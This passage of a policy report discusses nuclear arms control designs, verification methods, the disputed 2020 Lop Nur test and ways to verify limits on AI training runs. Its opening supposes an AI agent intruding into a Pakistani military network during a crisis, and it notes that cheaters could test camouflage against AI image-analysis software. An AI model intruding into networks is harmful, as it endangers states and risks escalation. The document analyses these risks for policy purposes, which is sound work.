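The American and Chinese texts provide for a channel between the two countries, so neither country would have to use it to warn Australia. Australia would have to rely on its own investigators, the AI company or a separate message from Washington. As a close American ally, Australia could probably expect such a message, but Pakistan might not be able to.

If an American company's AI agent entered a Pakistani military network during a crisis with India, Pakistan would suspect India first. The United States might know within days that the agent was American, but it would have no agreed way to say so, and Pakistan might not believe it. A rule requiring the developer's government to warn every affected state would cover this case. National computer emergency teams already exchange technical warnings, and governments could use them for these notices without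 opening the American-Chinese channel to everyone.

Such a rule would not cover every agent. Lee and Hedlin note that once a developer has published a model's weights, it knows much less about who is using the model and how. If somebody in a third country ran a Chinese model on rented computers and it carried out an attack, the Chinese government might know no more about the attack than the victim did.

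### Who answers, and how much to reveal

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutes. According to the Logogram recommendations, staff on existing lines lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is. But technical staff can't order a military alert to end, so the channel would also need a quick route to the defence ministries. Trade officials have led the dialogue so far, and without that route a warning about a missile-warning network could get stuck with them.

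An honest notice may reveal secrets, such as a flaw in the sender's model, the weakness that let the agent in, or how the sender detected the agent. The receiving state could then use the same weakness elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The first notice could therefore be very short. It might give the time, the addresses of the affected computers, whether the agent was still active and how to block it, and state that the government had not ordered the intrusion. This would help the victim stop the agent without describing how the model worked. The victim would have to trust the government's denial until investigators had compared their records.

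Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' maritime safety talks. They find that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The maritime talks have lasted since 1998, but they were among the meetings China cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China also suspended other talks, including those on law enforcement and climate, according to ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*. Regular meetings would help officials agree on definitions and get to know each other, but they can't guarantee that anyone will answer during a political crisis.

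Xi has now asked for such contact himself. At a three-way summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, he called for regular high-level exchanges, open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He also said the three countries should communicate in advance on sensitive issues, according to Global Times' *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China’s Shenzhen* (2026). A launch notification agreement between China and the United States would be one modest way to act on this. Russia already has one with each of them, and China would only have to give notice of tests that American satellites would detect anyway.

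## What a limit on several unequal arsenals could look like

Notifying a rival before a missile launch doesn't stop either side from building more missiles. To limit their arsenals, governments would have to agree on numbers, starting from stockpiles of about 4,400 warheads in Russia, 3,700 in the United States and 620 in China. The table applies six possible limits to these three countries. The figure of 1,550 comes from New START, the launcher freeze comes from a proposal described below, and the other ceilings are illustrations. A launcher is a silo, truck or submarine tube that fires a missile, and the launcher limits also cover bombers.

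| Design | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads | Little or no cut | Little or no cut | Could deploy about 1,500 more |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 warheads in the stockpile | Cuts 2,700 | Cuts 3,400 | Could add 380 |
| Stockpiles in the ratio 5:5:3, with the United States at 3,700 | No change | Cuts 700 | Could add 1,600 |
| Freeze on strategic launchers | Stays below 800 | Stays below 800 | Stays at about 550 |
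| Equal ceiling of 1,400 launchers of all kinds | Could add about 400 | Could add up to 600 | Could add about 30 |
| US and Russian stockpiles cut to 1,500, then a Chinese cap of 1,000 | Cuts 2,200 | Cuts 2,900 | Could add 380 |

### Equal ceilings

An equal ceiling avoids ranking the countries, but a number that suits all three is hard to find. A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China, which has about 34, deploy about 45 times as many. A ceiling of 1,000 warheads for the whole stockpile would hold China near the Pentagon's projection for 2030, but the United States and Russia would have to give up about three-quarters of their weapons while China added more.

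In *The Three-Competitor Future* (2023), Rusten and Melamed, who both worked on arms control at the US National Security Council, would keep the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia in a new ten-year agreement and bring China in later. They think a US force of this size would deter Russia and China until at least 2035, provided that Russia's force stays roughly equal and China doesn't exceed the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon then expected it to have by that year.

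Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, objects that the United States is now likely to face two nuclear peers and can't verify what Russia is doing. The lack of verification is a good argument against Putin's offer of September 2025, which included no inspections, but not against the treaty with inspections that Rusten and Melamed want. The prospect of two peers is a strong argument only if American weapons must be able to destroy both rivals' forces.

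Rusten and Melamed would also restrict particular kinds of weapon. One option is to ban silo-based missiles with several warheads, which make a first strike more attractive. Russia would give up more than the United States, whose silo-based missiles now carry one warhead each. A ban could also set a precedent for China before it decides how to arm its new silos.

### Fixed ratios and the Washington Naval Treaty

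Five unequal powers accepted a fixed ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap those under construction. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he also proposed fixing their total tonnage in these ships at a ratio of 10:10:6.

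Japan wanted 10:10:7, and the US Navy preferred 10:10:5. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed an attacking fleet had to be about 50 percent stronger than the defending one. At 10 to 7, the American fleet would have been 43 percent stronger than Japan's, but at 10 to 6 it was 67 percent stronger.

The Washington naval treaty allowed the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. Japan accepted its lower limit. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in making the Americans reduce their fleet too. The treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from expanding many of their Pacific bases, and larger bases would have helped them fight near Japan.

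The treaty restrained the ships it covered. The powers scrapped older battleships and stopped building new ones. A 1930 agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), extended the pause to the end of 1936.

Competition moved to cruisers because the treaty did not limit their number. It limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991), but a navy could build 20 cruisers of the largest size, or 200,000 tons, without breaking the rules. The powers had to meet again in 1927 and 1930 to deal with the resulting race.

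Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that the 1930 agreement contained many exceptions and "escalator clauses", which let a party build more if a country outside the limits did so. A nuclear treaty could use such a clause to let China add warheads if India did. But those added warheads would also worry the United States.

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the limits had benefited Japan strategically, but its naval leaders objected to them, and many resented a ratio that ranked Japan below Britain and the United States. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931, so its plans in Asia increasingly conflicted with American and British interests.

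Critics of nuclear arms control blame the naval treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War. But American negotiators faced opposition at home to paying for ships. Without the treaties, Congress might have funded few additional ships while Japan built as many as it could afford.

A 5:5:3 ratio today would let China more than triple its stockpile, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. A ratio based on the present American and Chinese stockpiles would be about 6 to 1, which would put China much further behind than the naval treaty put Japan. A smaller fleet may lose the decisive battle, but a state with a sixth of its rival's warheads can still retaliate if enough of them survive. China could therefore accept the military disadvantage more easily than Japan could, though the damage to its prestige would be harder to accept.

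### A freeze at present levels

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026) that the United States and Russia hold their forces steady and press China, France and Britain to freeze their strategic launchers. He puts the American and Russian forces at fewer than 800 launchers each, China's at about 550, and France's and Britain's at about 100 combined. No country would have to destroy anything, and he argues that all five could still deter a nuclear attack.

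A freeze on launchers alone would leave room for more warheads. If China put three warheads on each of 550 launchers, it would deploy 1,650, more than New START allowed either the United States or Russia. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball also proposes that all five countries pledge not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers. This would keep almost 2,000 spare American strategic warheads in storage. But if China applied the pledge literally, it would have to leave most of its missiles without warheads, while the United States and Russia kept about 3,500 deployed between them.

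Opponents of a freeze say it would stop the United States from responding to China. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, cites Donald Trump's remark to American generals that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years, and infers that China is now adding about 200 warheads a year. Even at that rate, China would have about 1,620 warheads by 2031, less than half the present American stockpile. SIPRI estimates that China, India and North Korea together added only about 40 warheads in 2025, which suggests much slower growth. If Schneider is right, though, an early freeze would be worth more to Washington, because it would prevent about 1,000 Chinese warheads. The United States would still have to check whether China was obeying the freeze.

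The American government has also kept open the option of building new weapons that a freeze on strategic launchers would not cover. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* quotes Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, as saying in February 2026 that the United States could expand its forces and deploy new "theater range" nuclear weapons if the president ordered it. Such weapons are for use within a region such as Europe or East Asia. China supports a freeze on American and Russian forces. Liang reports that China's disarmament ambassador asked Washington to "respond positively" to the Russian offer.

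### One ceiling for all launchers

China, the United States and Russia are closer to equal if the count includes shorter-range and conventional missiles. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) develop an idea by Zhao Tong. They would count every launcher for ground-based missiles with a range above 475 kilometres, every submarine tube for ballistic missiles, and every bomber with a range above 2,000 kilometres. Each would count as one, whether it held nuclear weapons, conventional weapons or nothing. They estimated that China had about 1,000 of these in October 2021, the United States 986 and Russia more than 800.

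About 700 of China's launchers were for regional missiles, while nearly all American launchers were for long-range weapons. Under an equal ceiling, each government could choose its own mix. If China had reached the limit and wanted 100 more silos, it would have to retire 100 other launchers, such as trucks carrying missiles that can hit American bases in Japan. If the United States wanted more missiles in Asia, it might have to give up some of the long-range weapons that China fears.

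Acton and colleagues would set the ceiling slightly above the largest of the three forces. China has since built perhaps 350 silos, which would raise its total to about 1,370. A silo would count once it had doors, so inspectors would not need to know whether it held a missile. The United States could also come closer to 1,400 without building anything, because its several hundred HIMARS and similar rocket launchers would count once each type had fired a missile more than 475 kilometres.

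The threshold is 475 kilometres so that Russia could count a disputed cruise missile without admitting that it violated the 1987 missile treaty. The United States says the missile has a range of well over 500 kilometres and therefore violated the treaty, while Russia says the range is 480.

Under the proposal, the United States would also count the launchers at its land-based missile defence sites in Europe, which Russia fears could fire cruise missiles. In return, China and Russia would leave sea-launched cruise missiles out of the count, although the United States leads in these.

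American opponents would probably argue that the treaty would lock in China's lead in regional missiles and that the United States should build more of its own before negotiating. Acton and colleagues reply that few allies would agree to host many new American missiles on land, so the United States would give up an option it could hardly use. It could still put cruise missiles on ships and submarines.

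A launcher ceiling also ignores how many warheads each missile carries, so a submarine missile with eight warheads would count the same as a truck with one conventional missile. Acton and colleagues intended their treaty to accompany New START or a successor, which would limit American and Russian warheads. With neither in force, the two countries could stay under the launcher ceiling and still add many hundreds of warheads to their missiles.

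### Cuts by the largest arsenals, then a cap on the rest

China wants the United States and Russia to reduce their nuclear arsenals first. *Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026) quotes China's 2025 white paper, which calls for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the countries with the largest arsenals. Woolf says Beijing has often insisted that the United States and Russia bring their deployed forces closer to its own numbers before it joins formal negotiations.

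The strongest argument against this order is that China could keep building in the meantime. Suppose the United States and Russia took ten years to cut their stockpiles to 1,500 each, while China added 100 warheads a year. China would end up with about 1,620, more than either of them. Neither country is likely to begin these cuts unless China promises to stop at some number.

Rusten and Melamed suggest making the promises depend on each other. China, France and Britain would stay below agreed numbers of warheads as long as the United States and Russia had an agreement to succeed New START and met other commitments on Chinese and American security concerns. This would give Washington and Moscow some protection from the start. If Russia abandoned its treaty with the United States, China, France and Britain would all be free to expand their arsenals, though they would be no less constrained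 than they are now.

A limit on nuclear material could cap China's arsenal without a count of its missiles. Acton and colleagues propose that China and the United States stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China probably has enough for about 1,000 warheads, so if it stopped now, its stocks would set a rough upper limit without revealing where its weapons were.

China would give up more in such a deal, because the United States ended this production decades ago and has a surplus. Acton and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the United States offer in return not to test or deploy missile defences in space.

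### Short-range weapons, stored warheads and missile defences

The United States and Russia also disagree about which weapons should count. RUSI's *Beyond New START*, also by Woolf, explains that the Biden administration wanted to include Russia's theatre-range nuclear weapons and its new kinds of missile. Russia wanted limits on American missile defences and sea-launched cruise missiles, and on the British and French arsenals.

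Shorter-range weapons are hard to limit by capping their launchers, because the aircraft and trucks that launch them often have conventional uses that neither side wants to restrict. Acton and colleagues cite an American estimate of up to 2,000 Russian warheads for such weapons, compared with about 230 American ones. An equal limit of 230 on these warheads alone would require Russia to cut up to 1,770 and the United States none.

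To get around this, Rusten and Melamed propose that each side accept a limit on its whole stockpile and a lower one on deployed strategic warheads, and divide the rest as it likes. If the limits were 3,700 in total and 1,550 deployed, each side could have 2,150 other warheads. Russia could keep 2,000 short-range warheads and 150 spare strategic ones, while the United States could keep about 200 short-range warheads and 1,950 spare strategic ones. This would preserve Russia's advantage in regional weapons and the United States' greater ability to load extra warheads onto missiles.

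Poland or Estonia might see little benefit if Russia kept all 2,000 of its short-range warheads. Acton and colleagues also doubt that such a treaty would fully address allies' concerns, which are mainly about when Russia would use these weapons. But the limit would at least stop Russia from adding more without giving up something else.

A total limit would have to cover stored warheads, especially for China, which keeps nearly all of its weapons in storage. In late 2020 the United States and Russia agreed in principle to freeze all their warheads for a year but could not agree on how to verify the freeze. Stored strategic and short-range warheads are also hard to tell apart, because neither government lets foreign inspectors look at them directly.

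A cap on warheads must also account for missile defences, which reduce the number that would get through. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* suggests that Washington offer China a trade between interceptors and missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres.

One version would count armed satellites under the same ceiling as missile silos, submarine tubes and bombers. Acton and colleagues estimate that a space-based defence able to hit a missile just after its launch from anywhere on earth would need close to 1,000 armed satellites. Under a combined ceiling of 1,400, a country that built such a system would have only about 400 places left for its launchers and bombers. The United States would probably refuse these terms while it is pursuing Golden Dome. China and Russia have equally good reason to refuse a cap on missiles that leaves interceptors unlimited.

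### Talking without a treaty

Woolf compares four ways for the United States to proceed. One is to resume talks with Russia, which might restore limits and information about Russian forces. The main objections are that Russia has violated earlier agreements and that China would remain free to expand its arsenal. A treaty with inspections would partly address the concern about violations, and the United States could keep its duration short so that it could reconsider if China's arsenal grew faster than expected.

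The United States could insist that any limit include China. Beijing rejects this, although Woolf thinks that more modest talks on avoiding nuclear escalation might eventually lead to discussion of China's forces. The United States could also pause arms control and build up its arsenal first, as Austin Long and others suggest. Supporters hope that a stronger arsenal would improve the American bargaining position, but China and Russia might respond with more weapons instead of concessions.

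Woolf prefers that the three leaders agree on general principles, without seeking a treaty, while expert groups work on measures such as launch notices and rules to prevent military accidents. She concedes that this would do little about Russian and Chinese build-ups in the near term. But it would not require Washington to give up its own plans, and the experts might find something all three could accept.

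The leaders took a step in this direction when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kimball calls the outcome "woefully insufficient", since the five made the same declaration in 2022 and have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010. The declaration doesn't limit any weapons, so its value depends on what the new dialogue produces.

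### Limits on conduct

An agreement could limit when states may use nuclear weapons. In 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty not to use them first against each other, or issue a joint statement promising the same. China has promised no first use since 1964, so the treaty would add little to its formal commitments. The United States would give up the option of using nuclear weapons first to rescue an ally that was losing a conventional war. Russia would give up a similar option against NATO.

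American allies might then doubt that Washington could protect them from a large conventional attack. The promise would also be easy to break. The Soviet Union made such a promise in 1982, but Warsaw Pact plans that later became public still included early nuclear strikes, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

Supporters can reply that states could back the promise with visible changes to their forces, such as storing warheads separately from missiles. China has done this with most of its arsenal, but its new early-warning system could let it launch before an attack arrived. If it launched on a false warning, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

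Rodgers and Horschig (2026), in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, don't expect treaties that cut arsenals to return. They propose three rules instead:

- No nuclear weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids placing them in orbit, and Russia is allegedly developing one anyway, so a new promise might achieve nothing. Rodgers and Horschig want a verifiable agreement, which would add a means of checking that the old treaty lacks.
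- More openness about nuclear testing. The United States suspects Russia and China of very small tests, and the treaty banning nuclear tests doesn't define a test. The five might use talks on a definition to accuse one another, but a shared definition would at least show whether they disagree about the facts or the rules.
- No AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons. Russia objects that nobody could verify a ban. Rodgers and Horschig reply that several nuclear-armed states already require a human decision, so a ban would mostly confirm existing practice.

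Acton and colleagues would go further in space, with a 15-year ban on testing and deploying missile defence weapons there. Many members of Congress support such defences, and the Trump administration has made them part of Golden Dome. Acton and colleagues argue that the United States would probably never get a useful system for its money, but that China and Russia would build countermeasures anyway. Washington could ask for limits on Russia's new weapons in return for the ban. A ban would be easier to agree before the American flight tests due to start in 2027.

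A rule against attacks on nuclear command systems would protect the sensors and communication links that leaders need in a crisis. But many of the satellites that carry them also support conventional forces, so a country losing a war would have a strong reason to attack them. Acton and colleagues propose a more limited rule for China, Russia and the United States. Each would keep its satellites a minimum distance from the others' declared satellites in high orbits, and give notice if one had to pass closer.

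These zones could not stop an attack, but an approaching satellite would take longer to reach its target, and fewer innocent movements would look like preparations for war. China and Russia seem to want the ability to threaten American satellites, but they have a growing reason to accept the same rule because they are putting more of their own military satellites in high orbits.

The zones would not stop hackers. Rusten and Melamed suggest that Russia and the United States begin with talks on cyber threats to nuclear command and warning systems, and that China join as soon as possible. A ban on entering these networks would be simple to write, but a state that found an intruder might not know who had broken the ban.

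## Checking compliance among many states

A government is more likely to limit its weapons if it can check that its rivals are limiting theirs. A system of checks, or verification, has to reveal a serious violation early enough for other states to respond, though no system will reveal every violation. Verification also must not expose so many secrets that the inspected state would rather have no agreement.

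How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. In 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

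### Who inspects whom

Under New START, two states inspected each other, which made two inspecting relationships. If n states all inspect one another, there are n(n − 1) such relationships: 6 for three states, 20 for five and 72 for nine. New START allowed each side 18 inspection visits a year. If every state had the same allowance for each of the others, each member of a five-state treaty could host up to 72 visits a year, and each member of a nine-state treaty up to 144, or almost three a week.

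A single organisation that inspected every state would need only one relationship with each. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way when it checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. But an organisation that inspected arsenals would hold secrets about all its members, and one disloyal employee could tell India where Pakistan stores its warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from helping other countries obtain nuclear weapons, so inspectors from Brazil or Japan could not see anything that revealed a warhead's design.

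According to *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), the strength of a treaty's verification depends partly on whether the parties or an independent body carry out the inspections. Independence matters more as the number of members grows. If India reported a Pakistani violation, China might dismiss the report as Indian propaganda, but it would find the same report from neutral inspectors harder to ignore.

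### Why small arsenals have more to lose

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley draws on, argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also help it find targets to attack. If inspectors learn where ten mobile launchers are hidden, a state with 200 launchers still has 190 hidden, but a state with 12 has only two.

Silos are less of a problem because rivals can already see them from space. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, think China will become more willing to discuss reducing nuclear risks as it grows confident that its forces would survive an attack. If so, China's build-up could make it easier to negotiate inspections but harder to agree on limits.

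### What 18 visits can find

Suppose a state has 60 sites, three of which are in violation, and inspectors visit 18 chosen at random. The chance that they miss all three is 42/60 × 41/59 × 40/58, or about 34 percent, so they have about a 66 percent chance of visiting at least one. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of sites and violations.

| Sites | In violation | Chance that 18 visits include at least one |
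|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 30% |
| 60 | 3 | 66% |
| 60 | 6 | 90% |
| 180 | 3 | 27% |

The last row matters for any treaty that covers stored and short-range warheads. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such a treaty would involve many more locations than New START did, and that more inspections would be expensive for the inspectors and disruptive for the hosts.

Inspectors can also visit a site and miss the violation. If they recognised it only half the time, their chance of finding any violation in the example with three would fall from 66 to about 39 percent. More inspecting states would help, but only if they shared their findings and believed each other. Four rivals that each made 18 random visits would have a 99 percent chance of visiting at least one violating site between them.

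### Checking from space

Satellites can check some compliance without inspectors. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting missiles and bombers, but the United States and the Soviet Union observed it until 1986 and monitored each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence. Large construction projects are especially hard to hide. Building each American Minuteman silo, for example, meant digging a hole about 24 metres deep and removing some 1,100 cubic metres of earth.

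Morić and Korda propose building on this with *cooperative technical means*. The United States and Russia would return to New START's limits and data exchanges, but each would display its weapons to the other's satellites instead of admitting inspectors. They suggest that China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan might join a non-binding version.

| What the satellites check | What the host does | How the check could fail |
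|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo holds a missile | Opens the door at a time the other side chooses | An inflatable dummy could imitate a missile |
| How many warheads a missile carries | Uncovers the re-entry vehicles | A satellite cannot tell a warhead from a decoy |
| How many bombers and mobile launchers there are | Paints a code on each and displays it at its base | Two launchers could carry the same code and appear at different times |
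| Whether stored warheads stay in storage | Lays chains or sand on access roads, so that trucks leave marks | A few warheads could leave by another route |

Image quality limits what states can check by satellite. In a commercial image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps inside open submarine tubes were missiles or water seals. A secret photograph that Donald Trump posted in 2019 showed that American spy satellites could see details of 10 centimetres or smaller. Pakistan and North Korea have no similar satellites and would have to rely on other governments or companies. Commercial images are improving, though, and a government can publish them without revealing what its own satellites can do.

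Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass over more often than that to be sure of seeing the loading. Radar satellites help because they work at night and through cloud.

#### Where AI helps and where it fails

Such a system would produce more images than people could examine. Morić and Korda would have AI count and classify aircraft in radar images, then direct a sharper camera to read the codes on the bombers. Software could also compare radar images of a storage site from different days and alert an analyst to new vehicle tracks.

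Even fairly accurate software would raise many false alarms. If it checked 100 sites a day and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 365 false alarms a year. Making it less sensitive would reduce these but could also make it miss a real removal of warheads. Few images of actual violations exist to train it on, and a cheating government could test its camouflage against similar software. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists is studying the risk that biased training data could distort how AI interprets images of nuclear forces. A system trained mostly on Russian bases might mistake a routine Chinese practice for a violation.

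Morić and Korda argue that a refusal to explain suspicious activity is better evidence of cheating than any single observation. Their proposal therefore includes a commission where governments could ask for explanations. But an honest government might tire of answering a false alarm every day.

Morić and Korda argue that monitoring from a distance works, citing the State Department's confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed New START's limits in 2024. The department did not have the same confidence about small violations, which matter more where arsenals are small. China might also object to opening its silos, because an attacker could then see which ones were empty and ignore them.

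Satellites could also weaken the case for inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. A government that thinks its satellites show it enough may be less willing to let foreign inspectors into its bases.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

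New START allowed inspectors to use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear really was. Showing that an object is a real warhead is harder, because detailed measurements could reveal its design. One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurement but shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device isn't secretly transmitting data, and the inspector has to trust that it doesn't show green regardless of what it measures.

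Princeton physicists have proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its design. Inspectors send neutrons through the warhead towards a detector, which the host has secretly preloaded with counts so that a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000 at every point. Because the total is the same everywhere, it tells the inspectors nothing about the design. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, for example, the host preloads 700 counts there, and a fake that lets 250 through gives a total of 950.

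The host could cheat by loading a detector with 750 counts so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two detectors, and the inspector chooses which one to use on a warhead already known to be real, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. If the host has altered one detector, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, or about 97 percent over five rounds. The physicists have tested the idea on metal cubes but not on warheads.

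Several countries have practised inspection procedures together. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and Britons played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. France and Germany simulated dismantling a warhead in 2019. In 2023 the UN's disarmament research institute tested how inspectors could confirm that a former Swiss missile site at Menzingen held no nuclear weapons. None of the three exercises used a real warhead, but they suggest that countries without nuclear weapons can help with inspections without learning how to build such weapons.

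Morić and Korda propose beginning with visits to sites that the host has declared empty, like the visit at Menzingen. Inspectors would see little of value there, and satellites could then monitor the sites for new construction or deliveries.

### The dispute over a Chinese nuclear test

Governments can also disagree about what the same seismic data means. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called this "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries.

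Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 kilometres away. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

Others were less sure. The organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear tests recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause with confidence from its data alone (CTBTO (2026)). NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that the seismic waves could fit an explosion, but that an earthquake can produce a similar pattern when only one good station records it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive. The public evidence doesn't establish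 that China tested a weapon, although Washington may have intelligence it hasn't released.

#### What the monitoring network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network has 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which detect ground tremors, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, says the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Liang cites two experts who think it could detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites, where analysts can compare new signals with recordings of earlier tests.

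The United States says China hid its explosion by *decoupling*, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. The largest reduction in apparent size on record is 70-fold, in a salt formation. In rock like that at Lop Nur, the National Academies of Sciences expected a 20- to 40-fold reduction, which could make a 500-ton explosion look like one of 12 to 25 tons.

American officials have put the alleged Chinese explosion at 10 tons. If that was its apparent size, the real explosion could have been 10 tons in solid rock or 200 to 400 tons if muffled by a cavity. The difference matters because, according to the National Academies, a test below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while a larger one could help improve more advanced designs. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*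 that the United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled, or "decoupled", tests.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events, but only after it enters into force, which was not on track to happen according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons, including China and its accuser, the United States. Both are therefore holding up inspections that might help settle the matter.

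#### Proposals for site visits

On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss ways to build confidence about testing, including better detection of explosions of any size. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cites an October CNN report that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. A source said that China had raised the idea and that the United States was open to discussing test sites too. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied proposing visits, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

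Meanwhile, American officials were attacking the existing system. The US mission to the UN called the test ban "an unverifiable treaty", and Yeaw told an audience in New York that the treaty's monitoring could not enforce a ban on explosions of every size. He is right that distant sensors cannot rule out the smallest tests, but that is also a reason to bring the treaty's inspections into force, which his government has not done.

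Visits to test sites would probably do more to prevent future disputes than to settle the one over a suspected explosion in 2020. The most useful radioactive gases from an explosion that year would have decayed long ago, so inspectors might have to drill into the suspected cavity. Instruments placed beside test sites could record future explosions too small for the global monitoring network to identify. An arrangement among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still leave out India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have all tested more recently.

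### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply methods for counting and capping weapons to AI, which is a general-purpose technology. This is a good objection to limiting AI capability itself, but a weaker one to limiting the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity in buildings that satellites can see.

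Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation. Data centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. The agreement would aim to warn each government of what the other was building, without stopping either. Daley says this makes sense only if neither government expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance.

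Several things make such an agreement harder to check than a limit on missiles:

- The same chips can train a commercial chatbot in the morning and a military model in the afternoon. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn which data centres serve the intelligence agencies.
- Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. If the amount needed halved each year, a run just above the limit today would need only an eighth as much in three years and would no longer count.
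- A developer could split a run among data centres in several countries, each of which stayed below the limit. An agreement between two governments would miss the parts in a third.
- A finished model is easy to copy, so inspectors who discover a forbidden run afterwards may be too late. Developers can also improve a model without a new training run by giving it more computing time to work on each problem.

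Examining the model itself cannot yet replace other checks. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out how a model functions internally are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. If AI can infer a laboratory's plans from its electricity use and chip failures, a government will release less data. Its rivals will then be less certain that it is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the government more afraid of spying. Daley recommends that experts from both sides test in advance what each monitoring method can detect and what sensitive information it reveals.

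### What chips could report

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building part of the inspection into AI hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would be a second processor sealed in a casing with an AI chip. It could report what the chip had done without revealing the whole computation, and could block forbidden work. Governments cannot yet buy a flexHEG that they can trust.

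| Question | Could flexHEGs answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did these chips take part in a training run above the limit? | Yes, if nobody has tampered with them |
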